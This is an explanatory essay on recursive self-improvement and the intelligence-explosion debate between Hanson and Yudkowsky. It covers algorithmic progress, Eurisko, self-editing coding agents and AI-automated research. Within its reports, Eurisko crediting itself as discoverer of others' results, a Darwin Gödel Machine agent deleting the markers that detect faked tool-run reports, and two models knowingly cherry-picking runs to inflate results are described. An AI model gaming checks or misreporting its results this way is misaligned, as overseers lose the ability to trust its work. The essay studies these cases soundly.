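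Readers also argued about computing power. One suggested that if the chips of 2023 were sent back to 2008, researchers might still need many years to arrive at anything like GPT-3, because they wouldn't know what to run. If they received the recipe for a small language model instead, they could perhaps have it working within a year on the hardware of the time. The assessment cited AlexNet in its defence, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's main techniques already existed, and its developers made it work by running a much larger network on graphics chips. That is almost exactly what Hanson meant by implementing old methods more vigorously.

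The thought experiment shows that missing ideas can hold researchers back, but a small language model from 2008 would still have been far weaker than a large one. Another reader thought events had clearly favoured Yudkowsky on the generality of AI architectures and on how soon powerful AI might arrive, and Hanson on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. Splitting the credit this way seems better than naming a single winner, because the original debate combined claims that could be true or false independently.

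### Separating better methods from more computing

We can test part of the dispute with numbers. *Algorithmic progress* means gains in AI performance from better methods, with the amount of computation held fixed. Researchers often measure it by asking how much less computation a newer model needs to match an older one. They then multiply the gain by the growth in hardware:

effective computing power = training computation × algorithmic efficiency

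Suppose a model needed 60 units of computation to reach a certain score last year, and a new one needs only 10. Algorithms have become six times as efficient. If a company also uses four times as much computation, its effective computing power rises 24-fold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms, and by that measure algorithms account for about 56% of the increase.

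Companies rarely train new models to match old scores exactly, so researchers have to estimate the gain statistically. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, its *Capabilities Index*. The leading models improve by about 0.6 units a year on this scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI then uses data on training computation to estimate how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs and how much from better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that rate held for three years, a result that had taken 10^26 operations would take fewer than 5 × 10^23.

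Algorithms accounted for a smaller share of progress in older estimates. In the discussion of the 2023 assessment, its writer cited estimates that image-recognition algorithms became 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would account for less than 30% of the combined gain. A critic objected that a gain on one image test, measured in operations, isn't a gain in software generally. The figures for images and for language models also measure different things, so we can't conclude from them alone that algorithmic progress has sped up. But *My picture of the present in AI*, a more recent estimate, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms.

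These estimates depend on what counts as an algorithm. If a developer replaces badly written web pages with good textbooks and trains the same architecture with the same amount of computation, the model may score higher. A method that attributes all gains to software except those from training computation will count this as algorithmic progress, although only the training text has changed. *My picture of the present in AI* counts spending on data separately, so the two estimates divide progress slightly differently.

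Training on another model's answers makes the boundary even less clear. Hobbyists have improved small open models by training them on GPT-4's output. A small model trained this way seems very efficient because its measured training computation leaves out the computation that went into GPT-4. A sixfold annual gain could therefore include some of the content Hanson emphasised and some of the computing power used to build other models.

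### A few large changes or many small ones

Rapid algorithmic progress would fit Yudkowsky's view best if it came from a few insights, but Hanson could easily accept it if it came from thousands of small improvements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in hundreds of little ways. A reader of the 2023 assessment suspected that most of the difference came from much more computing power and the engineering needed to use it, and that later programmers would match GPT-4 with very simple code.

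A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, pointed to data from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The programmer whose program beat the best human players published a list of a year's changes and how much each had contributed to a gain of about 400 Elo points, a measure of playing strength. A player with a 400-point advantage can expect to score about 91% against an opponent. A couple of the changes contributed about 80 points each, together around 40% of the gain, while a few contributed 25 to 35 and many contributed less. This matches Hanson's expectation that there are some big insights and many small ones, though the data come from only one program.

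Language models may depend more heavily on one change, the switch from an older design, which reads text one word at a time, to the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations they tested in small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature added less than another tenfold, which left at least 99.5% of the estimated gain unexplained. Most of what they could then explain came from the switch to the transformer, which helped only modestly in small models but had a larger advantage as the amount of computation grew.

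Suppose, for example, that whenever the new design needs *N* units of computation to reach some level of performance, the old one needs *N*^1.25. When the new design needs 10,000 units, the old one needs 100,000, so the new design is ten times as efficient. When the new design needs a trillion units, the old one needs a thousand trillion, so the new design is a thousand times as efficient.

If this is right, one insight can be worth more than all the small improvements put together, as Yudkowsky believed. But somebody with only a desktop computer would have seen little of the benefit. The transformer needed large computers to show its advantage, and those computers would have achieved much less with the older design. We therefore can't say how much of the gain came from architecture and how much from computing power, any more than we can divide a field's area between its length and its width.

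Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to be a second large change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether steady or accelerating trends better predicted results they hadn't been fitted to, using four measures of AI ability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models were responsible for it. Here too, the improvement combines a new training method with more computation, since a model uses more computation when it thinks for longer.

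### What the leading companies have disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. Outsiders usually have to guess how much computation went into a commercial model, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for these models have typically been too high.

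If researchers overestimate the computation behind recent models by more than they do for older ones, they will attribute to hardware some gains that came from methods, and the estimate of sixfold a year could be too low. If they overestimate it by the same factor for all models, the annual rate won't change. Kaplan's statement is strong evidence that Anthropic's models have not improved mainly through larger training runs. But "algorithmic" again covers more than architecture, so his statement doesn't show that a few deep insights were responsible.

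Kaplan was answering Pachocki, who had just published figures for *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower for better predictors. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined results for 13 OpenAI models, which the company tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

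OpenAI's pretraining evidently improved a great deal, but the improvement could have come from better architecture, better data or more computation, since each would lower perplexity. Because the test consists of code, adding more or better code to the training text could also have lowered perplexity faster than the models improved in general.

Much of the progress doesn't show up in perplexity. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems, write programs and behave as an assistant. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), compared reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. At the same perplexity, these models still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily holds for the leading commercial models.

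Even Kaplan, who gives algorithms most of the credit, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to train models to find out whether a new method works, and some methods, such as the transformer, show their full value only in large ones. A company may therefore need a huge number of computers to find a method that lets it train its next model with fewer.

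## What "improving oneself" can mean

People did nearly all the work behind the algorithmic progress of the 2010s. Better image-recognition programs did not help design their successors. In Good's argument, a machine takes over that work, but it isn't always obvious whether one has. To tell, we have to ask which part of the machine gets better, who makes the change, and whether the change makes the next one easier. The last question matters because a program can rewrite all its own code without getting better at rewriting code.

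### Five levels

During Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate, Yudkowsky divided the work behind solving a problem into five levels. One of his examples was building a bridge:

| Level | What it contains | For a person building a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The particular problem | The bridge |
| Knowledge | Facts and skills | How gravity works, how much weight steel can hold |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge about how to find things out | Science and mathematics |
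| Cognitive | The algorithms that do the thinking | The brain's circuits for vision, memory and so on |
| Metacognitive | Whatever designed those algorithms | Natural selection |

Yudkowsky admits that the boundaries between the levels are partly arbitrary. The cognitive level is roughly architecture, while knowledge and metaknowledge are both content. He expects changes lower in this table to have larger effects, because the upper levels depend on the lower ones.

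Suppose someone asks an AI to write a chess program. The AI applies its knowledge and algorithms to an object-level problem, as a human programmer would. Then someone asks it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is also an ordinary programming problem, but if the AI stores its own memories in the old way, it can install the new algorithm in itself. It has then redesigned its own problem-solving system, so its object level and metacognitive level have become the same. Yudkowsky says recursion begins when a system's task is to redesign its own cognitive algorithms.

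Natural selection built human brains, and people used those brains to acquire knowledge and find better ways of acquiring more. But as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013, nobody could use the gains from farming, science or computers to grow a larger brain, speed up its neurons or improve its basic algorithms. He concluded that human history is a poor guide to how fast a machine could progress if it could do these things.

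An AI that makes its memory 1% better meets the definition, so a system can meet it without gaining much. Hanson also objected that being able to change one's own design doesn't bring "the wisdom to usefully make such changes". A person who could move any neuron in her own brain still wouldn't know which ones to move.

### When a gain feeds back

A $10,000 bond at 5% interest pays $500 a year. An investor who spends the interest has received $5,000 after ten years and $25,000 after fifty. If she buys more bonds with every payment, she has gained about $6,300 after ten years and $104,700 after fifty.

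Yudkowsky writes this difference as a change from one equation to another. Without feedback, the total *y* depends only on the time *t*:

*y* = *f*(*t*)

With feedback, the rate at which the total grows depends on the total itself:

d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*)

If *f* multiplies by a constant *m*, the first equation gives a straight line, *y* = *m* × *t*. The second gives exponential growth, *y* = e^(*mt*), if the total starts at 1. Yudkowsky uses the second equation to explain why we can't simply extend a trend from before the feedback started. He doesn't think anyone can predict a real AI by solving an equation like this.

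In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays $500 a year, spends the interest and believes he has discovered recursion. His income has risen to $100,500 and will stay there. Yudkowsky suggests testing whether someone has a strong feedback loop by giving him an unexpected $10,000. If he always invests half of any money he finds, his earning power rises. If he buys a $100 bond every year regardless, his earning power grows just as it would have without the extra money.

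Engineers use computers to design better computers, but Yudkowsky thought this feedback loop was weak. He applied his test by imagining that Intel's engineers had only ten-year-old machines, and guessed that the power of chips would then double every nineteen months instead of every eighteen. A reader objected that nobody could simulate the latest chips on such old hardware. Yudkowsky thought that engineers could link many old machines together, but he had no inside knowledge and invited correction from anyone who worked at Intel.

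He then imagined that the engineers were software running on the chips they designed. The first doubling in speed would take eighteen months. The engineers would then think twice as fast and need only nine months for the next doubling, then four and a half, and so on. If nothing got in the way, the infinite series would be over in three years. Physical limits would stop it long before that, and Yudkowsky didn't consider the scenario realistic. But it shows how much more feedback there is when researchers run on their product than when they only use it.

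Hanson replied that this model left out things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include. He also noted that factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth speeding up. Yudkowsky agreed that feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration. If *f*(*y*) falls to zero at some level, a system that reaches that level will stay there.

A small difference in the strength of a feedback loop can determine whether it dies out or grows. Yudkowsky compares a uranium pile in which each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 new ones with a pile in which it leads to 1.0006. If both start with 1,000 neutrons, the first has about 550 after a thousand generations and the second about 1,800. After ten thousand generations, the first has two or three left and the second has about 400,000. On this view, a slight improvement to an AI could turn a system that stalls into one that keeps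 improving.

Yudkowsky went further and argued that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. This is too strong. Suppose an AI's level starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square root. Growth then speeds up as the level rises, but less than proportionally. The level reaches 4 after two units of time, 36 after ten and 2,601 after a hundred, which is neither a stall nor an explosion. Any other power between 0 and 1 gives similar results. Uranium has a sharp threshold because each neutron has about the same chance of producing another regardless of how many there are, but improvements to an AI may well get harder to find as it uses up the easy ones.

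### A compiler and Eurisko

Yudkowsky gave two examples of programs that changed themselves without setting off a chain of further gains. One was an optimizing compiler, which translates other programs into instructions for a computer and makes them run faster. A programmer can make the compiler itself faster by running it on its own code, but this works only once. The faster compiler makes the same improvements as the original, so running it on its own code again produces the same code.

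Yudkowsky noticed an exception. If a compiler runs out of time before finding every improvement, a faster version of it will find more. Suppose the compiler makes itself 20% faster on the first run, and the total gain it can achieve is proportional to its speed. The second run brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%. Each additional gain is a fifth of the previous one, so the total never exceeds 25%.

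Eurisko was a much more ambitious attempt. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could apply them to each other. It once generalised a useful heuristic by changing an "and" in its conditions to "or". The new version's conditions were met far more often, but it was not useful any more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It kept one that forbade this kind of change, so it had learned something about how to improve its own heuristics.

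Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. Most players built about 20 large ships. Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computing time simulating battles and designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a different fleet. One general rule it had learned, to choose designs that were nearly but not quite extreme, was useful in both years.

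However, Lenat reviewed Eurisko's work about every twelve hours of running time, removing bad heuristics and rewarding ones he liked, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory. Eurisko's attempts to modify the code that controlled it always produced bugs. One new heuristic soon earned almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture. He had to put some code where the program couldn't change it.

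Lenat himself, rather than Eurisko, redesigned how the program represented its heuristics, and this was his most important improvement to it. The early heuristics contained blocks of code that averaged about 60 lines, and almost any change to them produced nonsense. Lenat split the blocks into small labelled parts of about three lines each, and changes then produced valuable heuristics much more often. After this redesign, Eurisko learned to define some new kinds of parts itself.

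Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about why Eurisko eventually ran out of useful changes. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most possibilities instead of trying them one by one. Hanson found Lenat's own explanation plausible, that the program knew too little. Both explanations attribute the failure to a lack of knowledge, so they are closer than the argument over Cyc would suggest. The remaining disagreement is about whether people could supply that knowledge by typing in facts.

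Eurisko is weak evidence about more capable systems. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) said that nobody seemed to have reproduced Lenat's results or even seriously tried. Yudkowsky called Eurisko's loop more closed than any before it, but Lenat corrected the program every morning, so it wasn't very independent. It stalled even with this help, so access to one's own rules isn't enough to keep improving. Yudkowsky argues that an AI begins as a "baby" that would stall almost immediately, so people must improve it until it can find substantial improvements by itself.

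### Whether people already improve themselves

Hanson doubted that recursive improvement was new. Companies use tools to make tools, and groups of tools sometimes improve each other quickly for a while. These bursts usually run out, and by his count no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to spend millions on a set of tools that improve each other and to keep the best versions for its own developers. It will sell almost nothing until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Engelbart's group, the closest real example he knew, never came near to dominating anything. Hanson had the same doubts about a small team of AI minds.

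Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools didn't help with most of the work. A word processor saves a writer from retyping pages, but she still has to think of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is typing and retyping, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. His team also depended on technology from the rest of the world. If a team makes only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky wrote that it would have been different if every mouse click had raised the user's IQ by a point.

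Yudkowsky had suggested, as a generous figure, that computers made people 10% better at solving problems. Hanson asked whether he really thought an office worker with modern tools was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the part of the gain that goes into further improvements. Hanson also pointed out that many innovations have given people new things to change, and so new ways to grow. He saw no reason to reserve the word "recursive" for changes to a mind's architecture.

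Yudkowsky's reason was that inventing farming, and using the surplus food to support more inventors, is a different process from rewriting one's own code. The two might behave alike, but we have to distinguish them before we can ask whether they do. Hanson answered that anything new can look unprecedented or familiar depending on which features we emphasise, so we need evidence about which features matter.

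Hanson used history to test the idea that changes to how people think matter most. If they do, the largest jumps in growth should have followed inventions such as writing and science. But few early farmers could write, and what people wrote didn't help farming much. Industry didn't follow directly from scientific thinking either. Hanson guessed that industry took off when the economy had become large and dense enough to support networks of specialists.

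Yudkowsky objected that growth is the wrong measure. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy. It will replace the old kind, yet the same territory may then support fewer wolves. He was interested in how quickly useful designs and knowledge accumulate, which may not show up in numbers of wolves or people. His objection is reasonable, but it makes his theory hard to check against history, as Hanson complained.

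By Yudkowsky's own test, people do have a feedback loop. If people in 1800 had suddenly been given a thousand years of additional scientific knowledge, later discoveries would surely have come faster. He accepted that human knowledge builds on itself strongly enough to keep growing. The ability to improve oneself is therefore not a useful way to distinguish machines from humans. People have been improving some parts of a large system while their brains stayed much the same, and the important question is how much their brains were limiting the rest of the system.

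### What a present AI system could improve

An AI system that a company uses for AI research could try to improve its stored knowledge, prompts, tools, training data, training method or architecture, the chips it runs on, or the organisation around it. We can apply Yudkowsky's test to each by asking whether a sudden improvement would make the next improvement come sooner.

New knowledge helps if it is about the work. A system that keeps notes on failed experiments won't repeat them. Learning the history of Portugal will make it more knowledgeable but probably no better at AI research. Prompts, which are the instructions a model receives, and tools, such as a program that tests code, are quick and easy to change. A good testing tool speeds up all later programming, including work on better tools. But the same model has to choose what to build and interpret the results, so these gains may run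 out as the compiler's did.

A system can improve its training data by removing bad text or writing practice problems. This leads to further improvement if the next model learns to do better research or write better problems. This approach works well when a computer can check the answers, as in Go. When nothing can check them reliably, the next model may learn the mistakes of the last one.

Better training methods and architectures have a more direct effect. If a new method needs half as much computation, the company can run twice as many experiments on the same computers, including some to find the next method. A better architecture could also make the researcher itself more capable, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software improvements could plausibly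 make progress faster and faster, even if the hardware stayed the same.

Faster chips speed up both the AI researcher and its experiments, but unlike software, they have to be manufactured. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops. It estimates that better chip technology could add about two jumps in ability the size of the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3, and that greater chip production could add another two to five.

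The delay matters, as the Chicago pile of 1942 shows. About 0.6% of its neutrons came out late, when fragments of split atoms decayed. Without them, each neutron would have led to only 0.9946 others on average, and the reaction would have died out. With them, the figure was 1.0006, and because the reaction depended on the late neutrons, its rate took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, if software gains weren't quite enough to sustain themselves and new chips made up the difference, AI progress could still accelerate, but only as fast as factories could deliver the chips.

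An AI system could also reorganise the company, for example by giving computers to the most promising projects or removing needless approvals. This would speed up every later project, but the gain may be limited because the delay from needless approvals can be removed only once.

Many of these changes would not alter the system that made them. If an AI designs a better architecture, the company will usually train a new model to use it, and the old model will be as capable as before. The AI will have built a successor rather than improved itself, although people who use the new model will still benefit.

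An intelligence explosion depends partly on which model does the next round of research. If the successor does it, the gain feeds into further improvements, even though no machine has changed itself. That mostly doesn't happen if the company sells the successor as a chatbot and leaves the research to the old model. Building a successor also takes a new training run, while a program that edits its own code can start using the change at once. But if the successor turns out badly, the old model is still there to try again, whereas a program that breaks its own control code, as Eurisko did, may not be able to repair itself.

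### When one slow part decides the outcome

Suppose that AI researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and a new system makes coding ten times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 60 hours for everything else and 4 for coding, so research as a whole is 100 ÷ 64, or 1.56, times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the other 60 hours would remain, and research would be only 1.67 times as fast. In general, if a component takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast,

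overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

However large *s* becomes, the result can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). For a component that takes 90% of the time, this limit is 10, and for one that takes 99%, it is 100.

If the system can speed up only one component of research, and researchers can't do without the others, the outcome therefore depends on which component it is. An AI could keep improving its coding forever, but further improvements would soon make almost no difference to the overall pace of research, no matter how much better each version was at improving the next. The limit is looser if researchers can replace slow work with fast work, for example by writing more code so that they need fewer experiments.

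Hanson's argument that minds have no one place to improve seems to make such a limit likely. But *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online list of objections and replies, answers him that an intelligence explosion doesn't require a breakthrough that improves everything at once. An AI might instead make dozens or thousands of separate improvements quickly. To see what this could do, suppose the other 60 hours consist of 30 for running experiments, 20 for deciding what to try and 10 for coordinating the team, and the AI makes one component after another ten times as fast:

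| Component improved | Hours needed | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 1 |
| Coding | 64 | 1.56 |
| Running experiments | 37 | 2.70 |
| Deciding what to try | 19 | 5.26 |
| Coordination | 10 | 10 |

Together the steps make research ten times as fast, though no single step even doubles its speed. The order of the steps doesn't affect the final result. So a mind made of many parts can improve enormously without a master part, as long as something can improve all the parts that matter.

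That condition is demanding because the machine in this example has to be good at programming, experimental work, judging ideas and management. Hanson would expect it to need separate skills and knowledge for each, while Yudkowsky would expect a system with good enough cognitive algorithms to learn them all. Some components may also be hard to improve for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as an experiment that has to run for five years to test whether a drug is safe for that long.

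Even when a machine can improve every component in turn, progress needn't accelerate. Suppose each of the four improvements takes a year's work at the original speed. As research gets faster, they take about 12, 7.7, 4.4 and 2.3 months. But if each one requires twice as much work as the one before, they take about 12, 15, 18 and 18 months. Research ends up ten times as fast in both cases, but in the second case no improvement takes less time than the one before it.

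## What AI systems have improved about themselves

AI systems have improved their own tools, some of the code that trains their successors, and the data they learn from. In most published experiments, the gains stopped within a few rounds or were too small to make the next round noticeably easier. Companies now report much larger effects from using AI in their own research, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

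### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the surrounding software that supplies the model's prompts, memory and tools and determines when it retries. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold. In most experiments with self-improving agents, only Σ changes, because editing files is far cheaper than training a new model.

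*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes the best-known of these systems. A Gödel machine, an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible for useful programs, so the Darwin version makes changes and tests them:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. That agent looks at a problem it failed to solve and edits its own code.
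3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems, and adds it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

On SWE-bench, a test made up of real bugs from public software projects, the share that the best agent fixed rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the kind a sensible programmer might make, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or writing several solutions and choosing the best.

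Editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. This seems to have happened to some extent, because the system did worse when the original agent had to make all the changes. But the process that picked agents from the archive never changed, and neither did the language model. Newer models have since scored well above 50% with simple scaffolds that people wrote, so replacing the model mattered more than 80 rounds of work on the scaffold.

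The system also repeated one of Eurisko's tricks. Its developers wanted to stop agents from reporting tool runs that never happened. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the developers used to detect these false reports.

Later systems changed more of the process. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants do. This matters because the best programmer in the archive may not be the one whose changes lead to the best successors. The Darwin machine bases each change on a single agent's attempt at a single task, whereas the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) draws on comparisons and does consistently better than rival systems on the same two benchmarks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes is part of the program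 that the agent can edit. That comes closer to recursive self-improvement than the original did.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a general reason for such systems to level off. If an agent can only ever reach a fixed set of changes, it will eventually use up the good ones. Progress can keep accelerating only if the set keeps growing. For example, if an agent can think of 50 useful changes, and one of them is a tool that lets it discover 30 more, its progress could speed up for a while even though its model never changes. But the paper argues that an agent with an unchanging model will still eventually reach a limit.

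Both sides of the old debate can accept these results. Hanson would recognise a list of small, separate improvements. Yudkowsky wouldn't have expected an intelligence explosion, because the agents never changed the algorithms behind most of their thinking.

### Making training cheaper

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, helped speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. It uses Gemini to propose changes to a program, runs each new version, scores it automatically and builds on the best. It found a way to make a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. The overall gain was so small because, by the bottleneck formula, the multiplication took only about 5% of the training time to begin with.

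This gain meant that Gemini models had helped make the next Gemini cheaper to train. But if every generation saved another 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve the cost. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each round of improvement took months. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing power. This saving can't be repeated many times either, because a scheduler can only recover computing power that is being wasted.

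People still found some of the deeper improvements. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. In October 2024 a human contributor introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. According to the contest's records, AI systems helped with four recent improvements. In January 2026 an AI method also beat the best human versions of a program used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, by more than 15%. The expert engineers who set the task said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

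An AI that executes known strategies better than anyone is very useful, and if Hanson is right that most progress comes from small improvements, it could speed up most AI research. It would help less with research that depends on a few new ideas like Muon.

### Models that learn from their own answers

A model can also produce its own training data. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh and colleagues (2023) had a model write many solutions to mathematics and programming problems, trained it on the solutions that a computer could confirm, and repeated the process. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse, probably because it learned its small set of practice problems too closely.

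Answers to most everyday questions can't be checked automatically, so Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model grade its own answers and learn to prefer the ones it had graded highly. The share of its answers that a judge preferred to those of GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and to 20.4% after a second. The model also became a better grader, which improved the grades it was trained on, but the second round brought no more gain than the first. The judge was another language model, and such judges tend to prefer long answers. The model's answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, so some of the improvement may not have been real.

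AlphaGo Zero is still the best example of this kind of loop. A computer can also check many answers in mathematics and programming, but developers have to keep finding new problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

### AI systems as AI researchers

In the experiments so far, people decided what the system should improve and how to score it. An intelligence explosion would require machines that can do more of the research themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours on graphics chips, a strong existing method to beat and no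 access to the internet.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Epoch AI credited it with 15% after adjusting for the slowdown it caused in training and for some improper gains. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models then exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best ones, although their own reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Reporting only the best runs can make a useless method appear to work. If the method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above its true level.

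Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they only had to carry out a known idea. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, which suggests that carrying out the idea was difficult too.

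SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success. Most human researchers who spent 3,000 chip-hours looking for a new method would probably not find anything as good. Epoch AI has also reported on only one method so far, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse. The test is good evidence that these agents could not replace a successful research team, but it doesn't measure how they compare with an average one.

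In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that hadn't yet been published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' own authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy with a different answer, though they are also the most likely to notice when an answer misses the point.

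The agents did much better in an experiment on AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked them to reduce ten faults in language models that public benchmarks already measured, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked on tests they hadn't trained for, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the original. They also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

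That comparison favours the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and one attempt to propose a method, while an agent could train a model, look at the scores and try something else. Letting the researchers do the same would be fairer but much more expensive, and the agents' ability to make so many attempts is an advantage in practice. The agents were improving other models, so the gains didn't feed back into their own ability.

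### Why automatic scoring matters so much

The agents did best where a computer could check within minutes or hours whether a change had helped. With a reliable score, an agent can make up for poor judgement by trying more things. Natural selection does the same on a much larger scale, and so did Eurisko when it tested thousands of fleets. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the two unpublished papers, argues that most benchmarks don't reveal poor judgement because they test agents only on tasks where success is easy to verify.

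A researcher often has to decide whether a question is worth asking, or whether an odd result is an error or a discovery. No program can score these decisions immediately, and it may take years to see how they turn out. Companies also train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, so models get far more practice at the parts of research that can be scored than at the rest.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other agents catch. If a company relied on that research to build its next model, the errors could carry over into later research.

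Hanson can cite this pattern as support, since it suggests that research is a collection of separate abilities and that being superb at programming doesn't give a system the others. Yudkowsky could answer that the agents lack insight, as he thought Eurisko did, and that a better architecture might supply it. But it counts against him that systems with such broad knowledge and so much skill at learning from feedback still lack insight.

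### What companies report

Inside the companies, agents work alongside people who supply the judgement. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its products and research systems in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in early 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity. Programmers with AI assistance may also write a lot of code that they wouldn't previously have thought worth the trouble.

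Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its own progress had not sped up significantly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the official documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, one of DeepMind's new models, lists Google's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

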